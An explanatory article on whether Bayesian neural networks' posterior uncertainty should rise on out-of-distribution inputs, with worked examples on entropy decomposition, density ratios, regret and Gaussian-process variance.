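# Whether Bayesian posterior uncertainty should be expected to flag out-of-distribution inputs

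## What are posterior uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, instead of one fixed setting. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike a model's training data. Many researchers expect a BNN's uncertainty to rise on unfamiliar inputs, which would let the network detect them without extra training. Critics reply that uncertainty about a prediction and the novelty of an input are different quantities, and that one need not rise with the other.

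A classifier trained on labeled photographs of cats and dogs outputs two probabilities for any photograph, one for "cat" and one for "dog", that add up to one. If a user gives it a photograph of an airplane, both labels are wrong, but the two probabilities still add up to one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the classifier may well be confident here if the airplane happens to have features that separate cats from dogs. A Bayesian treatment cannot supply the missing class, but its advocates hope for an output near 50/50, or some other sign of doubt, so that the user knows not to trust the answer.

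### From prior to posterior predictive

Ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights, w, that fits the labels well, and the model predicts with that setting alone. The Bayesian procedure keeps many settings and weighs them by plausibility. It starts with a prior, p(w), which expresses how plausible each setting is before training on any photographs. A common choice, also used in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), is a Gaussian centred on zero for every weight. Together with the architecture, this prior implies one on functions from photographs to probabilities, called the function-space prior.

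The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training set D. Suppose D holds ten photographs. A setting that gives probability 0.9 to the right label each time has a likelihood of 0.9 to the tenth power, about 0.35; a setting that manages only 0.6 each time has about 0.006. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood and rescales the result so that it adds up to one:

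p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

This is the posterior. If the prior treated the two settings alike, the posterior favours the first by roughly 58 to 1. To predict the label y of a new photograph x, one averages the predictions of all settings, each with its posterior weight. The result is the posterior predictive:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Practitioners have to approximate the posterior for real networks, because nobody can compute p(D), which sums over every possible setting of the weights. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples that approach the exact posterior, but it takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout, a popular method that needs much less, switches off random units of the network at prediction time and treats each pass as one draw from an approximate posterior. With each method, the user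 averages the outputs of a handful to a few hundred networks.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A prediction's confidence is the largest probability it assigns to any class. Confidence can be low for two reasons. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not remove. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that even the true model could not tell whether it shows a cat or a dog. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the training data leave open which model is true and the candidate models make different predictions for the input.

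The usual way to separate them goes through entropy, which measures in bits how evenly a prediction spreads its probability: H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). For two classes it is 1 at 50/50 and 0 at complete certainty. A standard identity then splits the entropy of the posterior predictive:

H( p(y | x, D) ) = E H( p(y | x, w) ) + I(y; w | x, D)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the entropy of each network's prediction, averaged over the posterior (E stands for that average). It is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if we knew the weights, so researchers treat it as aleatoric. The second term, the mutual information between the label and the weights, is the epistemic part. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain it as the amount we would learn about the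 weights from being told the label of x.

Two posterior samples are enough to illustrate the split. The cases below are similar to examples in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016) that use the same two animals. Each prediction lists the cat probability first, and the last three columns are in bits.

| Photograph | First network | Second network | Average | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
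|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Airplane, as hoped | 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Clear cat | 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The blurred animal and the airplane have the same averaged prediction and the same total entropy. Only the mutual information separates them, because it is zero when the networks give identical probabilities and large when confident networks contradict each other. Predictive entropy alone is therefore a doubtful signal of novelty, since it is also high for an ordinary cat in bad light. Both measures can also miss a novel input. Mutual information can never exceed total entropy, as Smith and Gal note, so if every network in the posterior gave 99/1 for the airplane, both measures would be low.

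*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) questions whether the two terms are appropriate measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. One difficulty is that mutual information stays small when the networks differ but none is confident. If one network gives 60/40 and the other 40/60, they favour different animals, yet the mutual information is only about 0.03 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, add that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another. In regression, where the output is a number, the epistemic measure is the posterior variance of the function, which describes how widely the networks' outputs for x scatter around their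 mean.

### Gaussian processes

Exact Bayesian inference is rarely possible for neural networks, so much of the theory uses Gaussian processes (GPs), for which regression needs no approximation. A GP is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. It is defined by a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel, which states how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated under the prior. Under the popular radial basis function (RBF) kernel, this correlation depends only on the distance between the inputs and falls quickly towards zero as they move apart, so a training photograph carries much information about near copies of itself and almost none about distant images. Some other kernels correlate distant inputs too. GPs are relevant to networks because, as Radford Neal showed in the 1990s, a BNN with one hidden layer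 becomes a GP as the layer grows infinitely wide, given a suitable prior. Later work extended this to deep networks, and D'Angelo and Henning (2021) recount both results in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. The resulting kernel depends on the architecture, particularly the activation function, which is the nonlinear step that each unit applies.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

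An OOD detector computes a score for each input and flags those whose score passes a threshold. The score may be one minus the confidence, the predictive entropy, the mutual information, or something unrelated to Bayesian inference. Researchers commonly compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one. For example, if three in-distribution photographs of cats and dogs score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, and two OOD photographs of airplanes score 0.40 and 0.90, the airplane scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have a perfect AUROC even when the probabilities behind its scores are very inaccurate.

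It is harder to say which inputs should get high scores. In the broadest usage, an OOD input comes from any distribution other than that of the training inputs, p(x). By this definition, a folder of only tabby cats can be OOD even though every photograph in it could have been a training photograph, and a detector that scores one image at a time could not identify any of them as OOD. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise defining OOD by mere difference and replace the definition with four types of distribution: transformed, related, complement and synthetic. They warn that people may think they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

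D'Angelo and Henning observe that no universal mathematical definition of out-of-distribution exists. They use the term for inputs that are unlikely under p(x) and inputs outside its support, the region where p(x) puts any probability. A hairless cat in a diving helmet has low density but is still a possible cat photograph. The airplane lies outside the support if the process that produced the training set only ever yields cats and dogs. The true labelling rule p(y | x) is undefined outside the support, so no pair of cat and dog probabilities is correct for the airplane. Input novelty, meaning low probability under p(x), does not depend on labels.

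Benchmark builders tend to think in terms of labels instead. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their labels remain valid, so a pencil drawing of a dog is still labeled "dog". Under semantic shift, an input belongs to a class absent from training. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses this division to define its task, in which a model should classify the drawing correctly and reject only images of new classes. It groups these images as "near" or "far" according to how much their appearance departs from the training images, so a fox would be near and an airplane far. The drawing is improbable under p(x) and therefore novel by D'Angelo and Henning's standard, but a detector that flags it makes a mistake by the benchmark's standard. A claim that a method "detects OOD inputs" therefore means little unless the reader knows which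 definition it uses.

### Where the expectation came from

The idea that Bayesian uncertainty should mark unfamiliar inputs goes back to the first practical BNNs. In *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992), David MacKay argued that a classifier's output should come from averaging over the posterior, and he proposed a simple approximation that "moderates" the output of the single most probable network. For example, if that network's raw score for "dog" is 4, its probability for "dog" is 0.98. If the score has a posterior variance of 25, the moderated probability is about 0.77. Where the data leave little uncertainty about the score, moderation changes the probability little. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) credit MacKay with showing by experiment that the uncertainty of BNNs is naturally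 high in regions without training data. They add that theoretical analysis was still lacking almost three decades later, and they list low confidence on inputs that the training data do not explain among the field's main goals.

Yarin Gal's 2016 Cambridge thesis brought the idea to modern deep learning. Its opening example is a website that identifies dog breeds and receives a photograph of a cat, which Gal calls out-of-distribution test data. He writes that a possible desired behaviour is to return a prediction along with a warning that the point lies outside the data distribution. He connects this with safety through the examples of a diagnostic system that meets an unfamiliar structure in a scan and an assisted-driving system that mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. The thesis also made uncertainty estimates easy to obtain, since anyone with a dropout network could use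 Monte Carlo dropout to draw approximate posterior samples. Gal was more careful than many who cited him. Discussing the method's difficulties, he notes that a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on the kernel, and that someone who believes uncertainty should grow far from the data might choose the RBF kernel. On that reading, the growth is an assumption made by the modeller.

A year later, Kendall and Gal published the best-known measurements supporting this expectation. They trained a network to estimate depth in outdoor photographs and then ran it on indoor ones. The average epistemic variance rose from 2.78 on outdoor test images to 4.87 on indoor images, while the aleatoric variance hardly changed (0.485 and 0.461). For a network that labels the pixels of road scenes, the epistemic measure was almost nine times as high on indoor scenes. They concluded that epistemic uncertainty increases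 on unfamiliar data but aleatoric uncertainty does not, and that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty to detect situations they have never encountered.

Their figures support the first claim better than the second, because the road-scene network's aleatoric entropy also more than doubled on indoor images, from 0.111 to 0.264. A given level of epistemic uncertainty also doesn't show by itself that an input is out of distribution. A depth network trained on only a quarter of the outdoor images had a variance of 7.73 on outdoor scenes, well above the variance on indoor scenes of the network trained on all of them. These results all come from Monte Carlo dropout, on pairs of datasets that differ about as much as streets and living rooms do.

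Gal continued this work at Oxford. He and Smith wrote that a Bayesian classifier's uncertainty will, in theory, be high far from the training data, and used it to look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to provoke confident errors. They hypothesised that such inputs lie away from the natural images, and tested this on handwritten digits and on a dataset of cats and dogs. On the digits, they also found regions away from the data where the uncertainty was low. They blamed these on dropout's failure to capture the full Bayesian uncertainty, which left intact the expectation that the exact posterior would be uncertain there. In 2021 Gal's group, the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML), released Shifts, a large benchmark for robustness and uncertainty that includes data on vehicle motion.

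By then OOD data had become a routine test for new Bayesian methods. D'Angelo and Henning list seven papers from 2017 to 2021, two of them their own, that introduced methods of approximate inference and evaluated them in this way. They think this practice is misleading because if a better detection score counts in favour of an approximation, readers will infer that the exact posterior must be a good detector, which none of those papers had established. The practice has also spread to rivals of the Bayesian approach. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) presents a network that outputs belief functions over sets of classes, and she recommends it partly for its OOD detection. In July 2026 Gillis and Trappenberg stated as a premise, without defending it, that OOD inputs are "precisely where epistemic uncertainty should be highest".

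D'Angelo and Henning state the assumption that would make the expectation true, which is that the models in the posterior agree in their predictions on in-distribution inputs and disagree on OOD inputs. In the decomposition, this means that the mutual information is near zero wherever there were data and large everywhere else. Models can agree without being confident, as when two networks both give 50/50 for a blurred animal. For the small classifier, all plausible networks must give nearly the same probabilities for any photograph of a cat or a dog but split over the airplane, some giving 99/1 and others 1/99. Training data make agreement on cats and dogs more likely, because settings that fit them badly lose posterior weight. The likelihood contains no term for airplanes, so any disagreement about them has to come from the prior and the architecture.

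## Do epistemic uncertainty and input novelty measure the same thing?

Treating epistemic uncertainty as a novelty detector relies on the doubtful assumption that if an input is unfamiliar, its label is unknown. Someone who has never seen a hairless cat can still be sure that it is not a dog. The argument for the assumption is that epistemic uncertainty is ignorance, and a model should be most ignorant about the kinds of input it has never seen. *probly* (2026), which presents a software library of uncertainty methods, makes the argument in nearly these terms.

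### Two hypotheses

D'Angelo and Henning use a thought experiment to separate epistemic uncertainty from input novelty. A modeller considers only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. The data come from g, and their inputs all lie in one bounded region of the input space. Once the data have ruled out h, the modeller has no epistemic uncertainty at any input, inside that region or outside it.

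For example, suppose the only candidate functions are g(x) = x and h(x) = x + 1, each with a prior probability of one half, and the labels come from g with Gaussian noise of variance 1. After 20 labels, the odds in favour of g are typically around 22,000 to 1. The posterior variance of the function at x is the product of the two posterior probabilities and the squared gap between g and h, which is about 0.00005. Because the gap is 1 everywhere, the variance is the same at x = 1,000,000 as at x = 0.5, even if all 20 inputs were between 0 and 1.

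The outcome depends on which functions the modeller allowed. Suppose there is a third candidate, k, which equals g between 0 and 1 and differs from it elsewhere. Labels from that interval cannot distinguish g from k, so their relative odds stay at the prior value however many labels we collect there, and the posterior stays uncertain wherever the two functions differ. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes the general point that what training data determine always depends on the class of hypotheses, so the same data can leave a question open under one constraint and settle it under another.

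The thought experiment shows that Bayesian inference alone doesn't guarantee uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. It doesn't show that Bayesian neural networks are bad OOD detectors, because a neural network can represent far more than two functions. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that Bayesian statistics and OOD detection have no intrinsic connection, however well the model solves its task.

### A posterior without a model of the inputs

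Another argument applies to any BNN trained in the usual way. Write down a complete model of the data, in which inputs come from p(x | φ) and labels from p(y | x, w). For the cat and dog classifier, φ describes which photographs people take and w describes how the label depends on the photograph. If the prior treats φ and w as independent, Bayes' rule gives

p(w, φ | D) ∝ [ p(w) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) ] × [ p(φ) ∏ p(xᵢ | φ) ]

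The left bracket is the ordinary, unnormalized BNN posterior. The right bracket contains all the information in the data about how common different inputs are. A prediction averages p(y | x, w) over w alone, so the right bracket does not affect the prediction, and most people who train BNNs never write it down.

Liang, Mukherjee and West (2007), in *The Use of Unlabeled Data in Predictive Modeling*, derived this result to determine when unlabelled data can improve predictions. Under independent priors they cannot, because they enter only the right bracket. Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, point out that, as a result, no number of unlabelled test inputs seen during deployment changes the posterior over the weights. *Generative vs. Discriminative modeling under the lens of uncertainty quantification* (2024) reaches the same conclusion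 for Bayesian models that predict labels directly, so a million unlabelled photographs of airplanes would not change the classifier's posterior.

Epistemic uncertainty is defined even when the inputs have no distribution. One chemist chooses a set of temperatures by hand and measures a reaction at each. Another measures the reaction at whatever temperature the weather provides, and happens to get the same temperatures and results. If they use the same model and prior, they get the same posterior and the same uncertainty at every temperature. That uncertainty cannot be measuring p(x) for the first chemist, who chose the temperatures rather than sampling them from a distribution.

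The factorisation rules out only one reason to expect higher uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs, namely that an input's improbability itself adds to the uncertainty. The training inputs still affect the posterior over w, because they determine where the labels constrain the function, and the uncertainty at a new input still depends on how much the plausible networks disagree there. Labels may still constrain the function more tightly near the training inputs than elsewhere, depending on the kernel and architecture. For example, a GP with an RBF kernel satisfies the independence assumption, yet its variance rises away from the data.

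Some models do break the assumption. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, study tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are transformers trained on simulated tables to output posterior predictives. They call a prior separable if the input distribution and the labelling rule are independent under it, and they show that the priors of these models are not separable. Typically one random mechanism generates both inputs and labels, so a new input is evidence about the labelling rule. Taking that evidence into account changes the predicted probability of a label by

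Cov( p(y | x), p(x) ) / E[ p(x) ]

where the covariance and the mean run over the mechanisms that remain plausible after training. Suppose two mechanisms are equally plausible. Under one, a row like the new one has density 0.3 and the label "yes" with probability 0.9. Under the other, the density is 0.1 and the probability 0.2. A model that ignores the density predicts "yes" with probability 0.55. A model that uses it gives the mechanism with the higher density three times the weight and predicts 0.725.

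The extra information has made the prediction more confident, and the same can happen with an input unlike any in the training data. In one of Kobialka and colleagues' examples, the training data contain many points of one class and few of another, and the new point is far from both groups. The prediction shifts towards the rarer class because its location is less certain, so the new point could more easily belong to it. Letting the input distribution inform the posterior therefore doesn't guarantee high uncertainty on inputs unlike the training data.

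Unlabelled test inputs can influence an ordinary classifier only if researchers add an assumption that links the inputs to the weights, and two groups have added nearly opposite ones. Zhou and Levine assume that test inputs have clear labels, so they favour weights that give confident predictions on them and average several networks to keep some uncertainty. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) uses a prior that depends on the new input and favours weights that spread probability evenly over its possible labels. The same input would make each network's prediction more confident under Zhou and Levine's assumption and less confident under Slavutsky and Blei's, and Bayes' rule doesn't favour either assumption.

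### A straight line

A one-parameter model shows that epistemic uncertainty and input novelty can agree or disagree. Let y = wx + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The training set has 100 inputs, half at −1 and half at +1.

In such a model, precisions (inverse variances) add. The prior contributes 1 and each of the 100 training inputs contributes x², which is also 1, so the posterior variance of w is 1/101. The function's value at x is wx, so its posterior variance is x²/101, which does not depend on the labels.

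| Input | In training? | Variance, 100 points | Variance, 100 points, with intercept | Variance, 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 1 | half the time | 0.0099 | 0.0198 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | never | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The expectation holds at 10, where the variance is a hundred times as high as at the training inputs. It fails at 0, which is also absent from the training set but has a variance of exactly zero, because every line of the form wx passes through the origin. Adding an intercept with its own prior variance of 1 changes the formula to (1 + x²)/101, which is still lowest at 0. Mutual information, which is ½ log₂(1 + x²/101) for the model without an intercept, puts the inputs in the same order, with 0 bits at 0, about 0.007 at 1 and 0.50 at 10.

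When the variance is used to detect OOD inputs, the same model and posterior can give an AUROC of 1 or 0, depending on where those inputs are. The AUROC is 1 if they are all at 10. It is 0 if they are all at 0, because every OOD input then has lower variance than every in-distribution input.

In the last column of the table, the training set has 10,000 points instead of 100, and the variance at 10 drops to 0.01, about what it was at the training inputs with 100 points. The input 10 is just as novel, since its probability under p(x) is zero in both cases. The AUROC for inputs at 10 stays at 1 because the order of the scores is unchanged, but a variance threshold of 0.1 would flag these inputs with the small training set and miss them with the large one.

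### The best score for each task

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues compare the two quantities in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) by asking which score would be optimal for each task if everything about the data were known.

For OOD detection, let p_id be the density of the training inputs and p_ood the density of the OOD inputs. A detector sets C(x) = 1 if it flags x and 0 if it doesn't. If a false alarm costs c₁ and a miss costs c₂, the total cost is

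c₁ ∫ C(x) p_id(x) dx + c₂ ( 1 − ∫ C(x) p_ood(x) dx )

Flagging x changes this total by c₁ p_id(x) − c₂ p_ood(x), so the detector should flag x whenever that amount is negative, which means whenever

p_ood(x) / p_id(x) > c₁ / c₂

The best detector thresholds the density ratio, and the seriousness of each kind of error affects only where the threshold lies. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more OOD inputs at any given false-alarm rate, so the density ratio also has the highest possible AUROC. The ratio does not depend on labels or a loss function, so changing the labelling rule would not change it.

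The density ratio also differs somewhat from input novelty. In an example by Li and colleagues, the training and OOD inputs follow Gaussians with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2 respectively, so the ratio is e^(2x−2). An input at −3 is very unlikely under the training distribution but even less likely under the OOD distribution. Its ratio is about 0.0003, so the best detector classifies it as in-distribution. Novelty and the density ratio rank inputs the same way if the OOD inputs are uniform over the whole space, because the ratio is then a constant divided by p_id(x). People who call an input "novel" with no particular alternative in mind tacitly assume something like this.

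Epistemic uncertainty belongs to a different task. Paplhám and colleagues define the regret of a prediction as its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction for the same input. Suppose the true label probabilities at x are p and the model predicts q. Under log loss, which charges −log q(y) when the label turns out to be y, the expected loss is

E[ −log q(y) ] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

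H(p) is the entropy of the true probabilities, and no prediction can have a lower expected log loss. The regret is the remaining loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q), which is zero only if q = p.

A Bayesian learner doesn't know p and has to average over the posterior, letting each plausible network take its turn as the truth. The average is

E KL( p(y | x, w) ‖ p(y | x, D) ) = H( p(y | x, D) ) − E H( p(y | x, w) ) = I(y; w | x, D)

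This is the mutual information. In the earlier example of two networks that contradict each other about the airplane, the averaged 50/50 prediction has a regret of 0.92 bits if either network is right, which equals their mutual information. With squared loss, the regret is the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean, and its average over the posterior is the posterior variance of the function. In the straight-line model, x²/101 is therefore the squared error expected at x under the posterior, on top of the noise.

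Unlike the density ratio, regret depends on the loss. Paplhám and colleagues give the example of a photograph whose true probability of "cat" is 0.9, while the model predicts 0.55. The log-loss regret is about 0.42 bits. If the loss counts only wrong labels, the regret is zero, because the model still picks "cat".

At the input 0 in the straight-line model, the density ratio is infinite for any OOD distribution that includes 0, and the expected regret is zero. These values are compatible because the input certainly came from outside the training distribution, and the prediction for it is certainly right if the model is correct.

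Paplhám and colleagues also constructed a one-dimensional regression problem in which they knew every quantity exactly. Inputs run from 0.01 to 1. Near the left end, the true function oscillates quickly and the labels have little noise (region A). Around 0.4, the training density falls to 2% of what it would otherwise be (region B). On the right, the labels are very noisy (region C). The researchers fitted a Bayesian linear regression on bell-shaped features to 50 points. The model can represent the true function exactly, so a wrong model cannot explain any disagreement. They then used the optimal score for each task to select 20% of new, uniformly distributed inputs.

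The OOD detector selected inputs where training data are sparse, and the regret score selected inputs where the fitted function is wrong. A score for total expected error, which includes the noise, selected inputs in the noisy region. Two scores for active learning (the task of choosing which inputs to label next), one of them the mutual information, selected inputs whose labels would help most. Excluding the total-error score, which overlaps even less with the OOD detector, no two selections had a Jaccard index (the number of shared inputs divided by the number that either score selects) above 0.35. At 0.35, two selections of this size share about half their inputs, whereas two random ones would have an index of about 0.11.

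The comparison between the density ratio and the mutual information is the most informative, because a Bayesian learner can compute the mutual information but needs the true function to compute the regret. The two scores agreed on at most about half of their selections, even though the posterior was exact and the features were local, which should have helped them agree. One reason is that mutual information in this problem depends on the posterior variance divided by the noise variance, so a rarely sampled input with noisy labels can score low. Paplhám and colleagues designed the problem to make the scores disagree, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary data, but they also report that real methods often rank differently on the two tasks.

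### Is regret the better thing to measure?

A defender of Bayesian uncertainty can accept all of this and argue that it favors their approach. People who run a classifier on a photograph usually want to know whether to trust the label, not whether the photograph is unusual. Expected regret is suited to that purpose because it measures where a lack of data could make the prediction wrong. An unfamiliar input need not be flagged if the model predicts its label correctly.

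Slavutsky and Blei give an example in which epistemic uncertainty and input novelty differ. A classifier has a single input variable, and small values belong to one class and large values to the other. If the training data all lie near the boundary between the classes, the classifier does well even on extreme values it has never seen. If the training data all lie at the extremes, it does badly in the middle, because the data don't determine where the boundary is. Slavutsky and Blei use the example to criticize methods that measure distance to the training data, which flag the unseen inputs in both cases. An ordinary posterior handles both cases correctly, because the plausible classifiers all agree about the extremes after training near the boundary, but disagree about the middle after training at the extremes.

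Li and colleagues, who criticise OOD detection with classifiers, also think many users should prefer a model that copes with images from another hospital to one that only flags them. D'Angelo and Henning likewise describe a modeller who knows that a function is periodic and can therefore be justifiably certain far from the data. The reply is also consistent with *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), which argues that a measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision at stake and its loss. The same paper says the usual view has misleading implications, including Kendall and Gal's statement that epistemic uncertainty increases for out-of-data examples.

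Epistemic uncertainty and input novelty often go together in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three versions of epistemic uncertainty, each based on a different loss, on networks trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Of the three, mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably, although according to the paper this may depend on the kind of shift and the evaluation setup. Such results are a reason to expect a useful correlation, but they do not show that the two quantities are the same.

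There is also an argument that unfamiliar inputs ought to produce uncertainty even for someone who cares only about errors. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, treat prediction as a game against nature, which may choose any labels at all outside the training domain. With two classes, a prediction of 99/1 risks a log loss of 6.6 bits if nature picks the other label, while 50/50 costs 1 bit whatever happens. The prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is therefore uniform outside the domain, and Liu and colleagues prove this for a broad family of loss functions. Their optimal prediction mixes the two cases:

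p(y | x) = p(y | x, in domain) × P(in domain) + uniform × P(not in domain)

If the trained model gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and the input has a 90% chance of belonging to the domain, the mixture gives "cat" a probability of about 0.93.

This is the best argument for wanting posterior uncertainty to flag out-of-distribution inputs, but an ordinary posterior doesn't achieve that goal. The formula uses the probability that x belongs to the training domain, and by the factorisation argument a BNN's posterior over weights contains no estimate of it. Averaging over a posterior also doesn't guard against the worst case, because labellings that the prior makes implausible get little weight however much damage they would do. Liu and colleagues therefore make the network sensitive to distance from the training data, using a Gaussian process as its last layer and a constraint that keeps distinct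 inputs apart in its hidden layers. They add that a uniform prediction is conservative. For example, a classifier trained on trucks may reasonably favour "truck" when given an image of a pickup.

The defenders' reply works well when one of the available labels is correct. A pencil drawing of a dog is still a dog, so low uncertainty does no harm if the model labels it correctly. The reply fails for the airplane because regret compares a prediction with the best possible one, and there is no best prediction when both labels are wrong. Mutual information can still be computed, but it measures disagreement between wrong answers. Detecting airplanes requires a measure of novelty or some other way to recognise new classes.

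Even where a right answer exists, expected regret is calculated under the model's own assumptions. Paplhám and colleagues note that it exactly matches mutual information only if the true labelling rule is in the model class. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accounts for this by listing uncertainty about a model's domain of validity separately from uncertainty due to finite data. The latter presupposes that test data arise in the same way as training data. In this scheme, a small posterior variance at a distant input means only that the uncertainty due to finite data is small.

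The straight-line model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the true function is x³, which equals x at both training inputs, −1 and +1, so labels at those inputs can't be used to distinguish it from the line y = x. With 10,000 points, the model predicts about 10 at x = 10, with a posterior variance of 0.01. The true value is 1,000, so the squared error is about 980,000.

Advocates of Bayesian methods can fairly object that the modeller should not have ruled out curves. Suppose the modeller instead considers only two functions, x and x³, and gives each a prior probability of one half. The posterior variance at 10 is then about 245,000, and more labels at −1 and +1 do not change it. If the modeller gives x³ a prior probability of one in a million, the variance at 10 is about 1. Both posteriors are exact, and they fit the training labels equally well.

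## When does posterior uncertainty follow the training data?

The prior determines where a posterior stays uncertain, so we have to examine each prior separately. For GPs, we can use the exact formula for the posterior variance to check whether uncertainty follows the training data under each kernel. The same formula applies to very wide BNNs.

### The variance formula

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the training inputs, k the kernel and s² the variance of the noise in the labels. The posterior variance of the function at a new input x is

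σ²(x) = k(x, x) − v(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ v(x)

The first term, k(x, x), is the prior variance at x, the uncertainty before training. The second term is the reduction due to the data. The vector v(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, so its entries are large when x is strongly correlated with those inputs. The matrix K contains the kernel values among the training inputs, and inverting it keeps near-duplicates from counting as separate evidence. Adding s² along its diagonal gives noisy labels less influence.

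Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026), in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*, stress that for a fixed kernel, a GP's posterior variance depends only on where the training inputs are, not on their labels. If we trained a GP on the cat and dog photographs with labels of −1 and +1, shuffling the labels would leave the variance unchanged everywhere. In practice, labels still affect the variance indirectly, because people usually tune the kernel to fit them.

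With a single training input, the formula becomes

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / ( k(x₁, x₁) + s² )

### Kernels that depend on distance

The RBF kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²), where the length scale l is roughly the distance over which function values stay correlated. Its prior variance is 1 at every input, so any difference in uncertainty between inputs comes from the training data. With one training input at 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a length scale of 1, the posterior variance is 0.01 at the training input, 0.64 at 2 and 0.98 at 3.

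Even a lot of data far from x barely reduces the variance at x. If all n training inputs are at least a distance r from x, they reduce the variance there by at most n exp(−r²/l²) / s². For 1,000 inputs at least five length scales away, with the same noise, the reduction is at most 0.0000014. For inputs close to the data, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, derived an upper bound on the variance that uses only the number of training inputs near x. With ten training inputs within half a length scale of x, the bound is 0.22 in this example.

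The variance of an RBF GP is therefore low near the data and close to its maximum far away. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, explained this by an analogy with kernel density estimation, which estimates p(x) by placing a small bump on each training input and adding up the bumps. The variance can be written in a similar form:

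σ²(x) = k(x, x) − Σ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

With an RBF kernel, the first term is constant and the sum is made up of Gaussian bumps centred on the training inputs. In their longer paper, D'Angelo and Henning conclude that epistemic uncertainty is, loosely speaking, a constant minus p(x).

The analogy is accurate when the training inputs are many length scales apart. K is then almost the identity matrix, and the variance is close to

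1 − Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / l²) / (1 + s²)

which is a constant minus a multiple of a density estimate. It becomes less accurate when the data are dense. In the example above, one label at an input leaves a variance of about 0.01 there, and ten labels at the same input leave about 0.001. The variance is divided by ten, whereas subtracting ten times as much density would make it negative. The weights βᵢ also behave differently from those of a density estimate. D'Angelo and Henning state that they are never negative, but this is not true in general. With training inputs at 0 and 1 and a new input at 2, the weight on the training input at 0 is about −0.35.

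Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, give a more precise relation for dense data. A leverage score measures how much one observation influences a fitted model. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) defines it for a GP as the posterior variance divided by the noise variance, so a result about leverage scores is also one about variance. Pauwels and colleagues' theorem covers the Matérn kernels, a family that also depends only on distance and has a parameter ν for the smoothness of the functions. In d dimensions, it implies that for large n

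σ²(x) ≈ c × ( s² / (n p(x)) )^(2ν / (2ν + d))

where c depends on the kernel but not on x. The product n p(x) is the expected number of training inputs per unit of volume around x, so the variance does fall as the density rises, but as a power of the density. The theorem treats an idealised case in which the true density replaces the finite sample, and it applies only inside the support. Pauwels and colleagues conjecture that it fails for the RBF kernel, because in their simulations a jump in the density also affected the score some distance away.

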